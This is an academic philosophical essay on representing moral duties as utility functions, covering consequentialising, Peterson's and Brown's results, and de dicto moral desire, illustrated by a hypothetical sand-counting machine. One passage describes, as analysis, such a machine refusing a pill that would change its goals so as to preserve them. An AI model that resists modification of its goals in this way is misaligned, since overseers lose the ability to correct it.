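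However, this argument needs fewer assumptions to rule out the reluctant counter than the indifferent machine. It needs realism and moral knowledge to show that the indifferent machine would believe that counting is wrong. The reluctant counter already believes this, and if internalism is true, the belief would motivate it just as much even if it were false. The argument against the reluctant counter therefore doesn't depend on there being moral facts. It needs only the claim that an agent's moral judgement always motivates it more than all its opposing motives combined. Hare held roughly this view, but Austin's example of the second helping of ice cream makes it hard to accept.

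## The view that a duty can be written into a utility function

The dutiful counter counts because it believes it has a duty to, so nobody has to explain how it can act against its own judgement. How to describe it is still an open question. Some philosophers hold that such an agent has an ordinary utility function, and that its duty is part of what the function measures.

Armstrong proposed the simplest function of this kind in 2012. Many systems of duty, he wrote, come to the same thing as maximising the expected value of a function that scores 1 for an agent whose decisions are all correct and 0 for any other. With only those two values to average, the expected utility of an option $a$ is the probability that the agent's record stays spotless:

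$$EU(a)=P(\text{every decision is correct}\mid a)$$

For the counter on Boracay, a correct decision is one that lets it count as many grains as it can. A storm that scatters a month of piles doesn't lower its utility, since the storm was not its decision, but one idle afternoon reduces it to zero. The utility function also stays the same if the counter changes its mind about its duty. If it concludes that it should guard turtle nests instead, it still maximises the chance of a spotless record, but different decisions now count as correct. An agent whose utility function was the number of grains would need a new function to make the same change.

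Armstrong also made the broader claim that we can describe any agent making finitely many decisions as maximising some utility function. This includes the reluctant counter, since we can give 1 to whatever it does. His claim about duty is more informative because it ties the score to what duty requires, so the agent can fail to get the highest score.

### Counting the act as part of its outcome

Moral philosophers had been working on the same translation for some time under the name of consequentialising. To consequentialise a duty-based theory is to rank outcomes so that choosing the top-ranked one yields the theory's verdicts. James Dreier's 1993 method is to take the features of an act that the theory treats as relevant and "build them into the consequences". If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence.

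One objection is that breaking a promise is something the agent does, while a consequence is something that follows. Baumann, in *Going Algorithmic*, describes an early reply from Andrew Oldenquist, who argued in 1966 that almost anything a person does can also count as a result of something else the person does. Lying, for instance, is a result of speaking in a certain way. Baumann thinks this comes close to redefining the word "consequence", and that seems right. Dreier's later suggestion is more natural. If I lie, it is true afterwards that I have lied. My lying did not cause that fact in the way it might cause a quarrel, but it would not be a fact if I had not lied. Most authors now take an act's outcome to be everything that would be true if the agent performed it, including that the agent performed it.

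The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen had already applied the idea to rights. He argued in 1982 that violating a right is bad in itself and should count in any evaluation of outcomes, whether or not it makes anyone unhappy. Peterson (2008), in *The Asymmetry Argument*, extends this to duties with the case of someone who promises to return a library book but flies to the Caribbean instead. Even if nobody at the library notices, the outcome includes a broken promise.

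This first step explains why it can be wrong to break a promise when breaking it would produce exactly as much happiness as keeping it. It explains little more, as a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* shows. If Abe keeps his promise, Bert and Carl will each break a comparable promise of their own. If he breaks it, they will keep theirs. According to common sense, Abe should keep his promise. But if each breach is equally bad, two are worse than one, so a ranking of outcomes that counts breaches places the outcome in which Abe breaks his promise above the one in which he keeps it.

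### Whose promise it is

Giving Abe's promise more weight does not fix the ranking, because everybody uses the same ranking. Suppose a breach by Abe has a disutility of 3 and a breach by anyone else has a disutility of 1. Abe now keeps his promise, since breaking it has a disutility of 3 and keeping it only 2. But if Bert could stop Abe from breaking his word by breaking his own, the ranking would favor Bert's doing so, since 1 is less than 3. According to common sense, Bert should keep his own promise, just as Abe should. As Baumann points out, to match common sense in both cases the ranking would have to put Abe's promise above Bert's and also Bert's above Abe's.

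Consequentialisers therefore give each agent a separate ranking. In Abe's, a breach by Abe has a disvalue of 3 and a breach by Bert has a disvalue of 1, and in Bert's the numbers are reversed. The outcome in which Abe keeps his word is then better *relative to Abe*, meaning that it ranks higher from his standpoint. It need not be better *for* him, since keeping the promise may ruin his week. According to *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, this approach accommodates an absolute ban by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies, or in this case to her own breaches.

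This second step requires little change from anyone who wants to describe a single agent, because decision theorists never assumed that different agents share a utility function. The traveller who likes Cardiff best does not have to persuade anyone else to go there, and the dutiful counter's function can include the counter's own conduct without implying that other people should care about it. Relative rankings are controversial because consequentialists traditionally spoke of *the* good, one scale for everyone, and they have to decide whether they can give that up.

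### When the promise falls due

Under Abe's ranking, his own breaches now count as especially bad, but they all count equally, which causes trouble when keeping one promise puts others at risk. Suppose he has promised to help a neighbour move house on Monday. If he keeps the promise, he will be exhausted, and there is a 30 per cent chance that he will then break his promises to five other people later in the week. If he breaks it, he will certainly keep the rest.

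Abe expects $0.3\times5=1.5$ breaches if he keeps Monday's promise and 1 if he breaks it. An agent that minimises its own expected breaches will break the promise, and would do so whenever the chance of the later collapse was above 20 per cent. Most deontologists would object that Abe may not wrong his neighbour on Monday to avoid wronging others on Thursday.

The 1-or-0 function gives the right answer in this case. If Abe keeps Monday's promise, he has a 70 per cent chance of a record with no breaches, so keeping it scores 0.7. If he breaks it, the score is 0. The function gives the right answer because it scores five breaches the same as one, so Abe can't justify a breach by pointing to the larger number it prevents.

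Consequentialisers usually instead make the ranking relative to the time of acting as well as to the agent, as Jennie Louise suggested in 2004. On Monday, Abe might assign a utility of −10 to a breach that day and −1 to any later breach. Keeping his duty on Monday then has an expected utility of −1.5, and breaking it has a utility of −10. The table compares the three functions.

| Abe's utility function on Monday | Keep | Break | Abe's choice |
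|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the number of his breaches | −1.5 | −1 | Break |
| 1 for a spotless record, otherwise 0 | 0.7 | 0 | Keep |
| Breaches today cost 10, later ones cost 1 | −1.5 | −10 | Keep |

### What happens after a lapse

A serious defect of the 1-or-0 function is that it scores every option the same once the agent has done something wrong. Suppose Abe breaks Monday's promise. On Tuesday he can keep his promise to visit his aunt, or he can break it and rob her as well. Both options score 0, as does everything else he could do for the rest of his life, because nothing can undo Monday's wrong. An agent that maximised this function would have no preference between repenting and committing more crimes, and no familiar moral theory treats a first offence in this way.

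A future lapse can have the same effect. If Abe's later collapse were certain, rather than 30 per cent likely, both options would score 0 on Monday, before he had done anything wrong. The function also gives the agent a reason to face as few decisions as possible. Someone who gets one decision in a hundred wrong has about a 90 per cent chance of making ten decisions without a mistake, but only about a 37 per cent chance of making a hundred. If the mistakes are broken promises, the surest way to avoid them is never to make a promise, but a duty to keep promises does not normally include a duty to avoid making them.

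Readers of *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function*, a post about Peterson's work, ran into the same difficulty. One commenter proposed representing a ban on lying by giving infinite disutility to lying *now*. The agent then needs a new function at each moment, with the infinite weight on lying at that moment, so no single "Kantian utility function" stays the same over time. Another reader asked why the new function must drop the weight on lying at earlier moments. Keeping it does no harm if the agent has never lied, but after a single lie all later behaviour would become arbitrary.

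The choice seems to be between a stable function that fails after one lapse and a series of functions that are less consistent with one another. Abe's costs of 10 and 1 are an example of the second. They still work on Tuesday, whatever he did on Monday, because Tuesday's breaches now cost 10. On Sunday evening, however, Monday's breach and the later ones all lie in the future and cost 1 each, so he prefers breaking Monday's promise, at a cost of 1, to keeping it, at an expected cost of 1.5. On Sunday he hopes that he will break his word the next day, and might pay someone to lock him in the house if he could, but on Monday he refuses to break it.

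A deontologist can answer that arranging to break a promise is itself wrong, and that Abe would be doing this wrong on Sunday. That is plausible, and Sunday's function can subtract 10 for it. But Abe still *hopes* to break the promise, even if it would be wrong for him to arrange it. It is unclear whether this is a fault in the translation or an accurate picture of a person with duties. Someone can reasonably wish she would turn out less scrupulous tomorrow and also think she shouldn't bring that about.

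### Reasons for wanting a translation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes consequentialisers by their aims. This matters here because only some of them would say that the dutiful counter really has a utility function with the duty written into it.

Some people, whom the encyclopedia calls earnest, think consequentialism contains an idea too compelling to give up. Philippa Foot, who was not a consequentialist, described it as the thought that nobody is ever right to prefer the worse of two states of affairs. Dreier noticed that defenders of common-sense morality suffer a kind of stigma for denying this, because it has a "paradoxical air" to say that morality sometimes requires us to do less good than we could. They no longer have to say this if we can rank outcomes so that the dutiful act always has the best one.

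Douglas Portmore is the most persistent of the earnest consequentialisers. He ranks one outcome above another for Abe if Abe ought to prefer it, rather than simply deriving the ranking from verdicts about what Abe ought to do. He thinks Abe ought to prefer keeping his own promise because Abe has a special responsibility for what he himself does. We can check claims about what someone ought to prefer against our other beliefs. Suppose a theory requires a mother to turn her daughter in to the police, but we are convinced that she ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't. Then we have to give up either the verdict or the conviction, and Portmore allows that it may be the verdict.

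Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, applies this to rules like the one against breaking promises. We can treat such a rule as restricting how agents may pursue their ends, or we can give agents a further end, which they achieve only by keeping their promises and which takes priority over minimising broken promises overall. Portmore prefers the second approach, partly because an end can be weighed against other ends. If he is right, the dutiful counter has a utility function in a full sense, because it aims to count as many grains as *it* can and the function measures how far it succeeds.

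Other consequentialisers, such as Dreier, in later work, and Louise, argue that a theory of duties and its consequentialist counterpart differ only in notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. On this view, "the counter does its duty" and "the counter maximises a function that includes its duty" would state the same fact, and we could stop asking which description is correct.

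A third group uses the translation because it is useful. Theories of duty often give firm verdicts when the facts are known but much less guidance when they aren't. A doctor who must not kill a patient still needs to know whether to prescribe a drug that might kill one. Seth Lazar consequentialises his own theory of duty so that he can apply decision theory to such cases, and he doesn't claim that the resulting function explains why anything is wrong. The objection that the translation is a gimmick is therefore much less serious for him than for the earnest consequentialisers.

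In *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) examined how well decision theory can represent moral theories. They found that it can accommodate plausible versions of the main rivals to consequentialism, but that other versions fit less easily. Decision theory is therefore not exclusively consequentialist, though it may not be neutral between moral theories. They also noted that even if a model gives the right answers about what to do, it may not capture the motivation behind the theory.

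### Peterson's theorem

Peterson tried to show that the translation is always possible. He wanted more than a ranking, because to calculate an expected utility we need to know how much better one option is than another. When Brutus considers what to do about Caesar, we can assign 0 to murder, 1 to prison and 2 to a polite request to resign, but those numbers only put the acts in order. An earlier proof by Graham Oddie and Peter Milne did supply distances between options, but it made every distance finite. Someone who thinks that violating a right is infinitely worse than respecting it would reject that.

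Peterson found his numbers in moral doubt. Even a person with firm principles is rarely certain which real act they favour. Did I promise the librarian to bring the book back today, or only say that I would try? We can therefore ask how probable it is that a given act has the highest moral status among those available. Write $p(x,B)$ for the probability that act $x$ comes top in the set of options $B$, and $p(A,B)$ for the probability that the top act in $B$ belongs to the smaller set $A$. He then borrowed an axiom from the psychologist Duncan Luce:

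$$p(x,B)=p(x,A)\cdot p(A,B)$$

In Luce's setting, this means that a diner who chooses first between red and white wine, and then between bottles, is as likely to end up with a particular bottle as one who chooses straight from the whole list. If the axiom holds, there is a function $u$ such that

$$p(x,A)=\frac{u(x)}{\sum_{y\in A}u(y)},$$

and it is unique apart from the choice of unit.

The proof mostly consists of setting $u(x)$ proportional to $p(x,B)$. Suppose I am 90 per cent confident that I ought to return the book, 8 per cent confident that I ought to keep it and apologise, and 2 per cent confident that I ought to keep it and say nothing. The utilities are then 90, 8 and 2. If I can't return the book because the library has closed, the formula gives apologising a probability of $8/(8+2)$, or 80 per cent.

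Peterson concluded that every moral theory has a consequentialist equivalent with numerical distances, even one that treats murder as infinitely bad. He defended the general thesis again in *A Royal Road to Consequentialism?* (2010). The theorem is correct, but its numbers are the wrong measure for the dutiful counter because they record how confident the agent is that an act is best, rather than how much the act matters. If I am 99 per cent sure that I ought to return a library book and 99 per cent sure that I ought not to kill someone, the two pairs of options get the same numbers. The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent prefers the gamble with the higher expected value of $u$, as it must if $u$ is its utility function. The proof also divides by the probability that the top act lies in the smaller set, so it fails for an agent with no doubts.

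Peterson drew a further conclusion, which gave the earlier paper its title. If consequentialists can imitate every rival theory and no rival can imitate consequentialism, it seems that we should all be consequentialists. However, the imitation appears to work in both directions. Baumann discusses a proposal by Benjamin Sachs to turn any consequentialist theory into a list of commands, one for each verdict. The list would be extremely long, but the utility functions didn't have to be short either. By this method, we could describe Bostrom's machine, whose only goal is to count sand, as following several billion commands. So the fact that we can translate one description into the other doesn't settle which one fits an agent.

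### Brown's limits

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argued that some theories cannot be translated into consequentialist terms. To make translation as easy as possible, he let consequentialists define "the good" as whatever agents ought to maximise, and required only that there be exactly one such thing. There might be nothing that agents ought to maximise, just as there turned out to be no "phlogiston", which chemists had defined as the substance that burning bodies release.

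Brown then proved that a theory's verdicts fit exactly one complete ranking of outcomes if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality.* Any two agents who face the same possible outcomes may choose the same ones.
- *No moral dilemmas.* In every situation, at least one option is right.
- *Dominance.* If $x$ is right and $y$ is wrong in some situation, then $y$ is wrong in every situation in which $x$ is available.

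A theory that tells Abe to look after his own promises, and Bert to look after his, violates the first condition. Brown considered letting the ranking vary with the agent, but rejected the idea because many rankings would then fit the theory, and his definition requires exactly one. No one ever has to choose between an outcome as seen by Abe and an outcome as seen by Bert, so changing how the two are ranked against each other would not change any of the theory's verdicts.

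That is a fair objection to the claim that there is one good for all of us to maximise, but it has little force against the claim that the dutiful counter has a utility function, because that claim concerns only one agent. Brown's own proof supplies a ranking for a single agent without the first condition. An outcome $y$ ranks at least as high as $x$ if the agent may choose $y$ when it has to choose between the two. Because there are no dilemmas, every pair gets a ranking. The ranking also can't run in a circle. If $x$ beat $y$, $y$ beat $z$ and $z$ beat $x$, then by dominance all three would be wrong when the agent could choose any of them, which would be a dilemma.

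So an agent's duties yield a complete ranking if they always leave it a right option and never violate dominance. But Brown deliberately set probabilities aside, and an agent choosing between options with uncertain outcomes needs more than a ranking.

Absolute duties can easily produce dilemmas. Suppose Abe believes it is always wrong to break a promise, and he has promised to be in two places at noon. By his own theory, whatever he does will be wrong. A utility function can't represent this verdict, because at least one of finitely many options always has the highest utility, and choosing such an option is supposed to be right. The 1-or-0 function gives both options 0, so it ranks them as equally good, although Abe believes both are wrong.

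Dreier replied that no plausible theory allows dilemmas, so consequentialisers lose nothing by leaving them out. Brown also finds dilemmas implausible, and counts it in favour of consequentialism that it rules them out, since a doctrine compatible with everything would be empty. Peterson instead made room for dilemmas by proposing that the ranking may be circular. If $A$ outranks $B$, $B$ outranks $C$ and $C$ outranks $A$, then every option has a better alternative, so every option is wrong. A view with such a ranking may still deserve to be called consequentialist, but no utility function can represent the ranking, because it would have to satisfy $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$, which is impossible.

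Peterson also suggested that the options in a dilemma might be incomparable, so that none is at least as good as all the others. Brown replied with the example of a tourist who is promised one of the most impressive sights in Britain and taken to Salisbury Cathedral. She can complain if Stonehenge is more impressive, but not if the two are merely incomparable, because then nothing surpasses what she saw. Likewise, an option that nothing surpasses is one of the best, so a consequentialist has to permit it.

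### Acts that are permitted but not required

The dominance condition causes trouble for any theory that leaves agents some freedom. To adapt Brown's first example to the beach, suppose a laxer counter believes its duty is to count at least 80 per cent as many grains as it could. It has three methods, which would yield 120,000, 100,000 and 80,000 grains. It has to reach 96,000, so the second method is permissible and the third is not. Then the machine for the first method breaks, and the only replacement yields 60,000. The most the counter could now count is 100,000, so it has to reach only 80,000, and the third method becomes permissible even though the second is still available. A single ranking can't account for this, because it would have to put the second method above the third before the breakdown and level with it afterwards.

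Self-sacrifice raises a similar problem. You have one aspirin and a severe headache, and a stranger has a mild one. Taking the aspirin yourself does more good, but surely you may give it away. In 1993 Ted Sider proposed ranking acts twice, once by the good of everyone and once by the good of everyone except the agent. An act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher both times. Taking the aspirin ranks higher the first time and giving it away ranks higher the second, so you may do either.

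Sider's rule lets people sacrifice themselves but never lets them favour themselves, and Portmore modified it to allow both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his version with two painkilling tablets. You need both to relieve a moderate pain, while two strangers with the same pain need only one each. Portmore keeps the ranking by the good of others, but in the overall ranking he gives the agent's own good ten times the weight. If relieving one person's pain is worth 1, taking the tablets yourself scores 10 overall and 0 for others, and giving them away scores 2 on both rankings. Neither option scores higher on both, so both are permissible. The number ten is arbitrary, as the encyclopedia notes, and Portmore has developed more elaborate versions.

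This is quite attractive as a theory of what people may do but, as Brown noted, it doesn't escape dominance. Suppose you can cure both your own headache and a stranger's, only the stranger's, or only your own, and each cure is worth 1. Curing only your own is wrong, because curing both is better overall and better for the stranger. Curing only the stranger's is permissible, because no option does more for others. If curing both is no longer an option, each remaining option is best on one ranking, so curing only your own becomes permissible. The two rankings give the verdicts Portmore wants, but they can't be merged into one utility function over the same outcomes.

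Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How It Matters*, developed a more general way to represent moral theories, by specifying which properties of the options matter in a given context and how they matter. This allows verdicts to change with the context. It also departs further from the idea of an agent maximising a single quantity.

The 1-or-0 function handles permissions surprisingly well. Any permissible act counts as a correct decision, so curing only your own headache spoils your record of correct decisions only if you could have cured both. This works because the function's outcomes include whether the agent chose correctly from the options it had. But the agent must work out what duty allows before it can assign any numbers.

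The original dutiful counter, which must count as many grains as it can, doesn't need such devices. Its options can be ranked by how many grains each lets it count, and that ranking doesn't change over time, so it always has a right option. But if it had a second absolute duty, never to crush a turtle egg, and eggs lay under every patch of sand it could count, it would break one duty by counting and the other by stopping. Both choices would then be wrong, which no ranking of outcomes can represent.

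## The view that one of the two is only a subgoal of the other

Writing a duty into a utility function leaves the dutiful counter with one thing to maximise. Many people would find it more natural to describe the counter as having two aims, one of which serves the other. It wants to do its duty, and it counts sand because it believes its duty requires this. On this description, it may count tirelessly, but it cares about grains only as a means, roughly as people would care about paperclips if a rich alien paid for them.

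Duty can also be the subgoal. Kant imagined a shopkeeper who never overcharges a child because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Similarly, a sand counter with a utility function over grains might keep its promises because agents that keep promises get to count more sand. It would neglect a duty if that let it count more, whereas the dutiful counter would accept counting less to do its duty.

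### What the counter would pay to learn

Suppose the dutiful counter is 90 per cent sure that its duty is to count. It gives the other 10 per cent to the possibility that it ought to be guarding turtle nests. Doing the right thing is worth 1 to it, and doing anything else is worth 0, so if it starts counting now, its expected utility is 0.9. A hermit on the island knows the answer and will reveal it for a fee worth 0.02. If the counter asks first, it will do the right thing whichever answer it gets:

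$$0.9\times1+0.1\times1-0.02=0.98$$

So it should ask. It would pay anything up to 0.1, which is the size of its doubt.

An agent whose final goal is to count would do so no matter what the hermit said, so it would pay nothing for the answer. It might pay for advice on where the sand is easiest to reach, but it would pay for moral instruction only if acting morally affected its count, perhaps because the islanders obstruct wrongdoers.

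The hermit also has to be reliable enough to change what the counter does. Suppose he is equally reliable about both answers. If he is right 85 per cent of the time and says "guard the nests", the counter should still think it about 61 per cent likely that its duty is to count. It would count whichever answer he gave, so his advice is worth nothing. The counter should pay him only if he is right more than 90 per cent of the time.

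It makes sense for the dutiful counter to ask because "do my duty" doesn't specify what to do. *A testable approach to AI value alignment* contrasts a machine that has the complete goal of making paperclips with agents whose goals describe some property of the world that they have to investigate. Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, gives the example of a voter who wants to do the right thing about raising the minimum wage but knows that economists who care about the poor disagree. She doesn't yet want either result, but she isn't indifferent, since she will read and deliberate before she votes.

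An agent can refuse to pay the hermit for reasons other than a love of counting. Perhaps it wants only to do what it *believes* to be its duty. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, points out that philosophers easily confuse this desire with the desire to do what is right. An agent that wants to follow its own belief already does so by counting, so it would gain nothing from the hermit and lose 0.02. It might even welcome a drug that made it believe its duties were light.

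Or perhaps the agent wants to count only if counting is its duty, and doesn't want to do its duty if that is something else. If the hermit says "nests", this agent loses its reason to count and gains nothing in exchange, so asking is worth only 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.88.

| What the agent wants for its own sake | Count now | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| To do its duty, whatever that is | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| To count | 1 | 0.98 |
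| To do what it believes to be its duty | 1 | 0.98 |
| To count, provided that counting is its duty | 0.9 | 0.88 |

Of these four agents, only the one that wants to do its duty, whatever that is, will pay. Willingness to pay is therefore better evidence than refusal, but it isn't conclusive, because the agent in the last row would also pay if it had another project worth more than 0.2 to turn to.

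Real agents probably have mixed motives. After years on the beach, the counter may have grown fond of counting, so that counting is worth an extra 0.3 to it, whatever else it achieves. Counting now is then worth 1.2, and learning the truth first is worth 1.27 before the fee, so the counter will pay at most 0.07 to learn it, down from 0.1. That maximum falls as the fondness grows, and reaches zero when counting matters to the agent as much as doing right. So counting may be partly a subgoal and partly a final goal.

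### Changing the counter's mind

A simpler test would be to convince the counter that it has no duty to count and see whether it stops. It should stop if counting is only a subgoal of duty, but it could also stop for this reason without having counted for duty's sake. Someone who learns that his favourite restaurant mistreats its staff may stop enjoying the food, though he never ate there out of duty. He had to think well of the place to enjoy eating there, but that wasn't the purpose of his visits.

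Offering to change the agent's goals tells us more. Imagine that the counter has learned that it ought to guard the nests but keeps drifting back to the sand out of habit. A pill would remove its fondness for counting. If its final goal is to do its duty, it has good reason to take the pill, since the fondness now gets in the way. An agent that counts for counting's sake would be inclined to refuse, for the reason Bostrom gave: a future self that doesn't care about counting will count less. (Whether it would be *rational* to protect a goal it had come to condemn is a separate matter.)

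The opposite pill would make the counter love counting for its own sake, permanently and above everything else. A counter that was certain of its duty might take this pill to work harder. One that is only 90 per cent sure should hesitate, because it would still love counting after a visit to the hermit. It would be giving up a plan worth 0.98 for one worth 0.9, and the extra enthusiasm would have to make up the difference.

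### Why the reluctant counter doesn't fit

The reluctant counter believes that counting goes against its duty, so it can't be counting in order to do its duty. It may well want to do its duty, but that is a reason for it not to count.

An agent that counts as a precaution is an apparent exception. Suppose it is 80 per cent confident that counting is a minor wrong, of size 1, and 20 per cent confident that *stopping* is instead a grave wrong, of size 10. Counting then has an expected wrongness of 0.8, and stopping has an expected wrongness of 2. A conscientious agent would count as a subgoal of duty, while thinking that it was probably doing something wrong. But it would also think that it ought to count given how little it knows, so it is less reluctant than it first appears. A fully reluctant counter thinks that it ought to stop, given everything it knows.

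The agent's counting could still be a subgoal of something other than duty. Most reluctant maximisers are probably employees. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong mentions people who need money for their final goals and will organise the logistics of genocide to earn it, or write emotional press releases that they don't agree with. A press officer may maximise favourable coverage while thinking it wrong, and her behaviour is easy to understand. An agent that counts reluctantly is clearly possible too, if it counts for wages.

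Calling the coverage a subgoal explains the press officer's devotion to it, but doesn't resolve the conflict between her goal and her wish to avoid doing wrong. She wants the money more, so the question we asked about the counting also applies to the money. Either she judges that earning it is best on the whole, despite the moral objection, or she takes the job against her own better judgement.

### Causes, parts and specifications

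"Instrumental" is an odd word for the relation between counting and duty. Buying a sieve is instrumental to counting because the sieve causes the tally to rise. Keeping a promise doesn't cause one's duty to get done in this way. Someone who promised to return a book does her duty by returning it, even if the return has no further effect.

Scholars of Aristotle have worked on this problem because he said that we deliberate about what is "towards" an end, a phrase that covers more than tools. In the 1970s, J. L. Ackrill compared buying a golf club with putting. A golfer does both for the sake of playing golf, but putting is part of the game, while buying the club only prepares for it. Philosophers call a means that is part of its end *constitutive*. The counter's work on Tuesday is a constitutive means to counting all week.

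David Wiggins, another reader of Aristotle from the same period, stressed a different relation, in which choosing a subgoal specifies a vague end. Someone who wants to give a friend a good birthday present doesn't yet know quite what she is aiming at. When she settles on a kite, she has worked out what a good present for this friend would be, and so has *specified* her end rather than found a means of producing it. The dutiful counter seems to have done the same. "Do my duty" was vague until the counter concluded that, for an agent in its position on Boracay, it meant counting sand. Each grain it then counts is part of doing its duty, while walking to the beach is an ordinary causal means to doing it.

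These differences don't affect the arithmetic in the hermit example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act. In a common version, it is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring the thing about. On that version, the counter desires to do its duty if it is disposed to do whatever it thinks will result in its having done its duty. Counting qualifies, whether it causes the duty to be done or is itself the duty.

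But the differences do affect what an agent is happy to skip. A golfer who finds a club in the attic is glad she doesn't have to buy one, but she wouldn't be glad if somebody else did her putting. The dutiful counter would gladly take a shorter walk to the beach, but if its duty is to count as many grains as *it* can, it can't skip the counting and still do its duty. We usually call something a "mere means" when we would skip it if we could, and in that sense the counting is not a mere means.

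Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, gives a more general reason for caution. She separates two distinctions, which Langton (2007) quotes. The first is between things people value for their own sakes and things they value for the sake of something else. The second is between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from another source. Philosophers who treat the two as the same tend to think that if something is good only because it is pleasant, it must be a mere means to pleasure.

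It would be the same mistake to treat the dutiful counter's counting as only a means to doing its duty. Counting matters to it only because duty requires counting, but on Korsgaard's view that doesn't make counting a mere means. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) illustrates the point with mementos. People value a memento because it connects them to someone they love, so its value comes from outside it. Yet they don't use it to get anything, and they value the connection in its own right. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) explains that moral philosophers traditionally assumed that valuing something for its own sake meant valuing it for its internal properties. Korsgaard, Shelly Kagan and John O'Neill all argued that people can do the first without the second.

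The counter might therefore count for the sake of counting, on condition that counting is its duty. This agent, shown in the last row of the table, has no reason of its own to pay the hermit, so it behaves differently from an agent that wants to do its duty whatever that is. Korsgaard's distinctions thus have practical consequences. "It counts because counting is its duty" is true of both agents, so we can't tell from it whether duty is the purpose of the counting or only a condition on it.

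Some philosophers would deny that duty is a further goal for the counting to serve. Carbonell discusses a view she finds in Jonathan Dancy and T. M. Scanlon, that calling an act right is giving a verdict on the reasons for and against it. A verdict doesn't add to the reasons that support it. If the counter ought to count because it promised a figure to an ecologist, then it should care about the promise, and "because it's my duty" only repeats that the promise outweighs the reasons against counting. This is plausible for an agent that has already reached its verdict. An agent still in doubt can't yet act on the stronger reasons, because it doesn't know which they are, but it can want to find out and act on them, and wanting this is enough to make it go to the hermit.

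### Is it a fetish to want to do right?

The philosopher Michael Smith thinks something is wrong with people whose concrete moral concerns are all subgoals of doing right. This is part of his case against externalism, the view that moral judgements don't motivate by themselves. Lillehammer reconstructs the argument with a voter who has always supported the libertarians. A friend convinces her that it is right to vote for the social democrats, and she becomes motivated to do so. If externalism is true, her new motivation has to come from something she already wanted. She had no wish to vote for the social democrats, so according to Smith, the externalist can only say that she had a standing desire to do whatever is right, and that she derives her particular moral wishes from it.

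Philosophers call this a desire to do right *de dicto*. Carbonell explains the term with James Dreier's sentence "Kalista desires to do what is right". On the *de re* reading, Kalista wants to do various things that are in fact right, such as looking after her children, whether or not she thinks of them as right. On the *de dicto* reading, she wants to do whatever turns out to be right, and she could want this without having any idea what it is. If the counter's counting is purely a subgoal of duty, its desire to do right is *de dicto*.

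Smith calls it "a fetish or moral vice" to have only the desire to do what is right. He thinks good people care directly about honesty, or about the welfare of their friends. He borrows the phrase "one thought too many" from Bernard Williams, who imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. The man has one thought too many if he thinks not only "it's my wife" but also "and morality permits saving one's wife in cases like this".

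Even if Smith is right, the dutiful counter can exist, because people do act on fetishes. His argument gives us a reason not to admire an agent whose every concern is a subgoal of duty, but it doesn't cast doubt on our description of that agent.

The reason also applies more to some duties than to others. Carbonell points out that if Americans switched to driving on the left, she would switch too, without caring directly about the left side of the road, and nobody would mind. But if she then hit an animal, people would expect her to care about the animal. Counting sand is more like driving on the left, and few people would think less of an agent that counted sand without caring about the grains. An agent that had a duty to protect turtles but felt nothing for them would seem colder.

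Lillehammer denies that the desire to do right is a fetish, even where direct concern would be natural. He describes a woman who has grown tired of her husband and meets a charming stranger at a party. For the moment she doesn't care about her husband's feelings, but she judges that an affair would be wrong. Her standing desire to do right stops her, and it is hard to see a vice in that. In another of his cases, a father discovers that his son is a murderer and believes he ought to tell the police, knowing that the son will be executed. Nobody should demand that the father have an underived desire to send his son to his death. If he goes to the police because it is right, this may be to his credit.

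Lillehammer also turns the charge of fetishism against Smith. Smith holds that anyone who judges an act right will be motivated to do it unless they are practically irrational. On this view, a man who became convinced that he ought to drown disabled babies would be irrational if he weren't motivated to do it. Lillehammer suggests that being motivated by one's moral judgements *no matter what they are* is also a kind of fetish.

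Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, an externalist, accepts that good people have the desire Smith objects to. According to Carbonell, she thinks that someone with a real fetish for morality would hold everyone to rigid standards and refuse to take seriously any question about what justified them, and that wanting to be moral involves neither. Svavarsdóttir adds that a desire can begin as a subgoal of being moral and later operate independently. Someone who starts visiting a lonely neighbour out of duty may come to like him, and then visit whether or not she is thinking about duty.

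Wallace (2001) largely agrees with her against Smith, but argues that her account makes moral motivation fetishistic in another sense. He emphasises that people who accept moral claims usually see them as reasons to act, rather than simply finding that they want to comply.

Carbonell gives direct desires and the desire to do right different roles. She imagines a committed painter in watercolours who becomes convinced that morality requires him to give up his art. His love of painting won't vanish immediately, and perhaps it shouldn't, since a love he could drop so easily would hardly have been a deep commitment. In the meantime, his desire to do right can move him to act when his direct desires don't. The desire to do right can also restrain direct desires. The drowning wife in Williams's example may want her husband to jump in without stopping to think, but if he could reach her only by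 driving his boat through twenty swimming children, he should stop and think.

Her reply weakens the charge considerably. Smith's fetishist has only the general desire, but the dutiful counter can have both that desire and a liking for sand. Bosco (2025) doubts that the charge defeats externalism. Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, describes how philosophers have also used the charge in a debate with Kant over whether acts done from duty deserve praise.

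### Rules that an agent keeps because they pay

The counter modelled on Kant's shopkeeper doesn't have this problem, because it has no desire to do right as such and keeps its promises in order to raise its tally. We can test whether a rule is only a subgoal by looking at what the agent does when it knows that breaking the rule would serve its final goal better. We would expect the agent to break the rule if it is only a subgoal, but to keep it if it is a deontological commitment.

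R. M. Hare, the sceptic about weakness of will discussed earlier, was also a utilitarian who thought that morality should aim at satisfying everyone's preferences as far as possible. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he divided moral thought into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as "keep your promises", and feel bad about breaking them. At the critical level, they choose which principles to live by on the basis of consequences. An "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias could think critically about every act. Human beings have little time, don't know enough, and are good at persuading themselves that their own case is special, so they will usually do more good by sticking to the principles.

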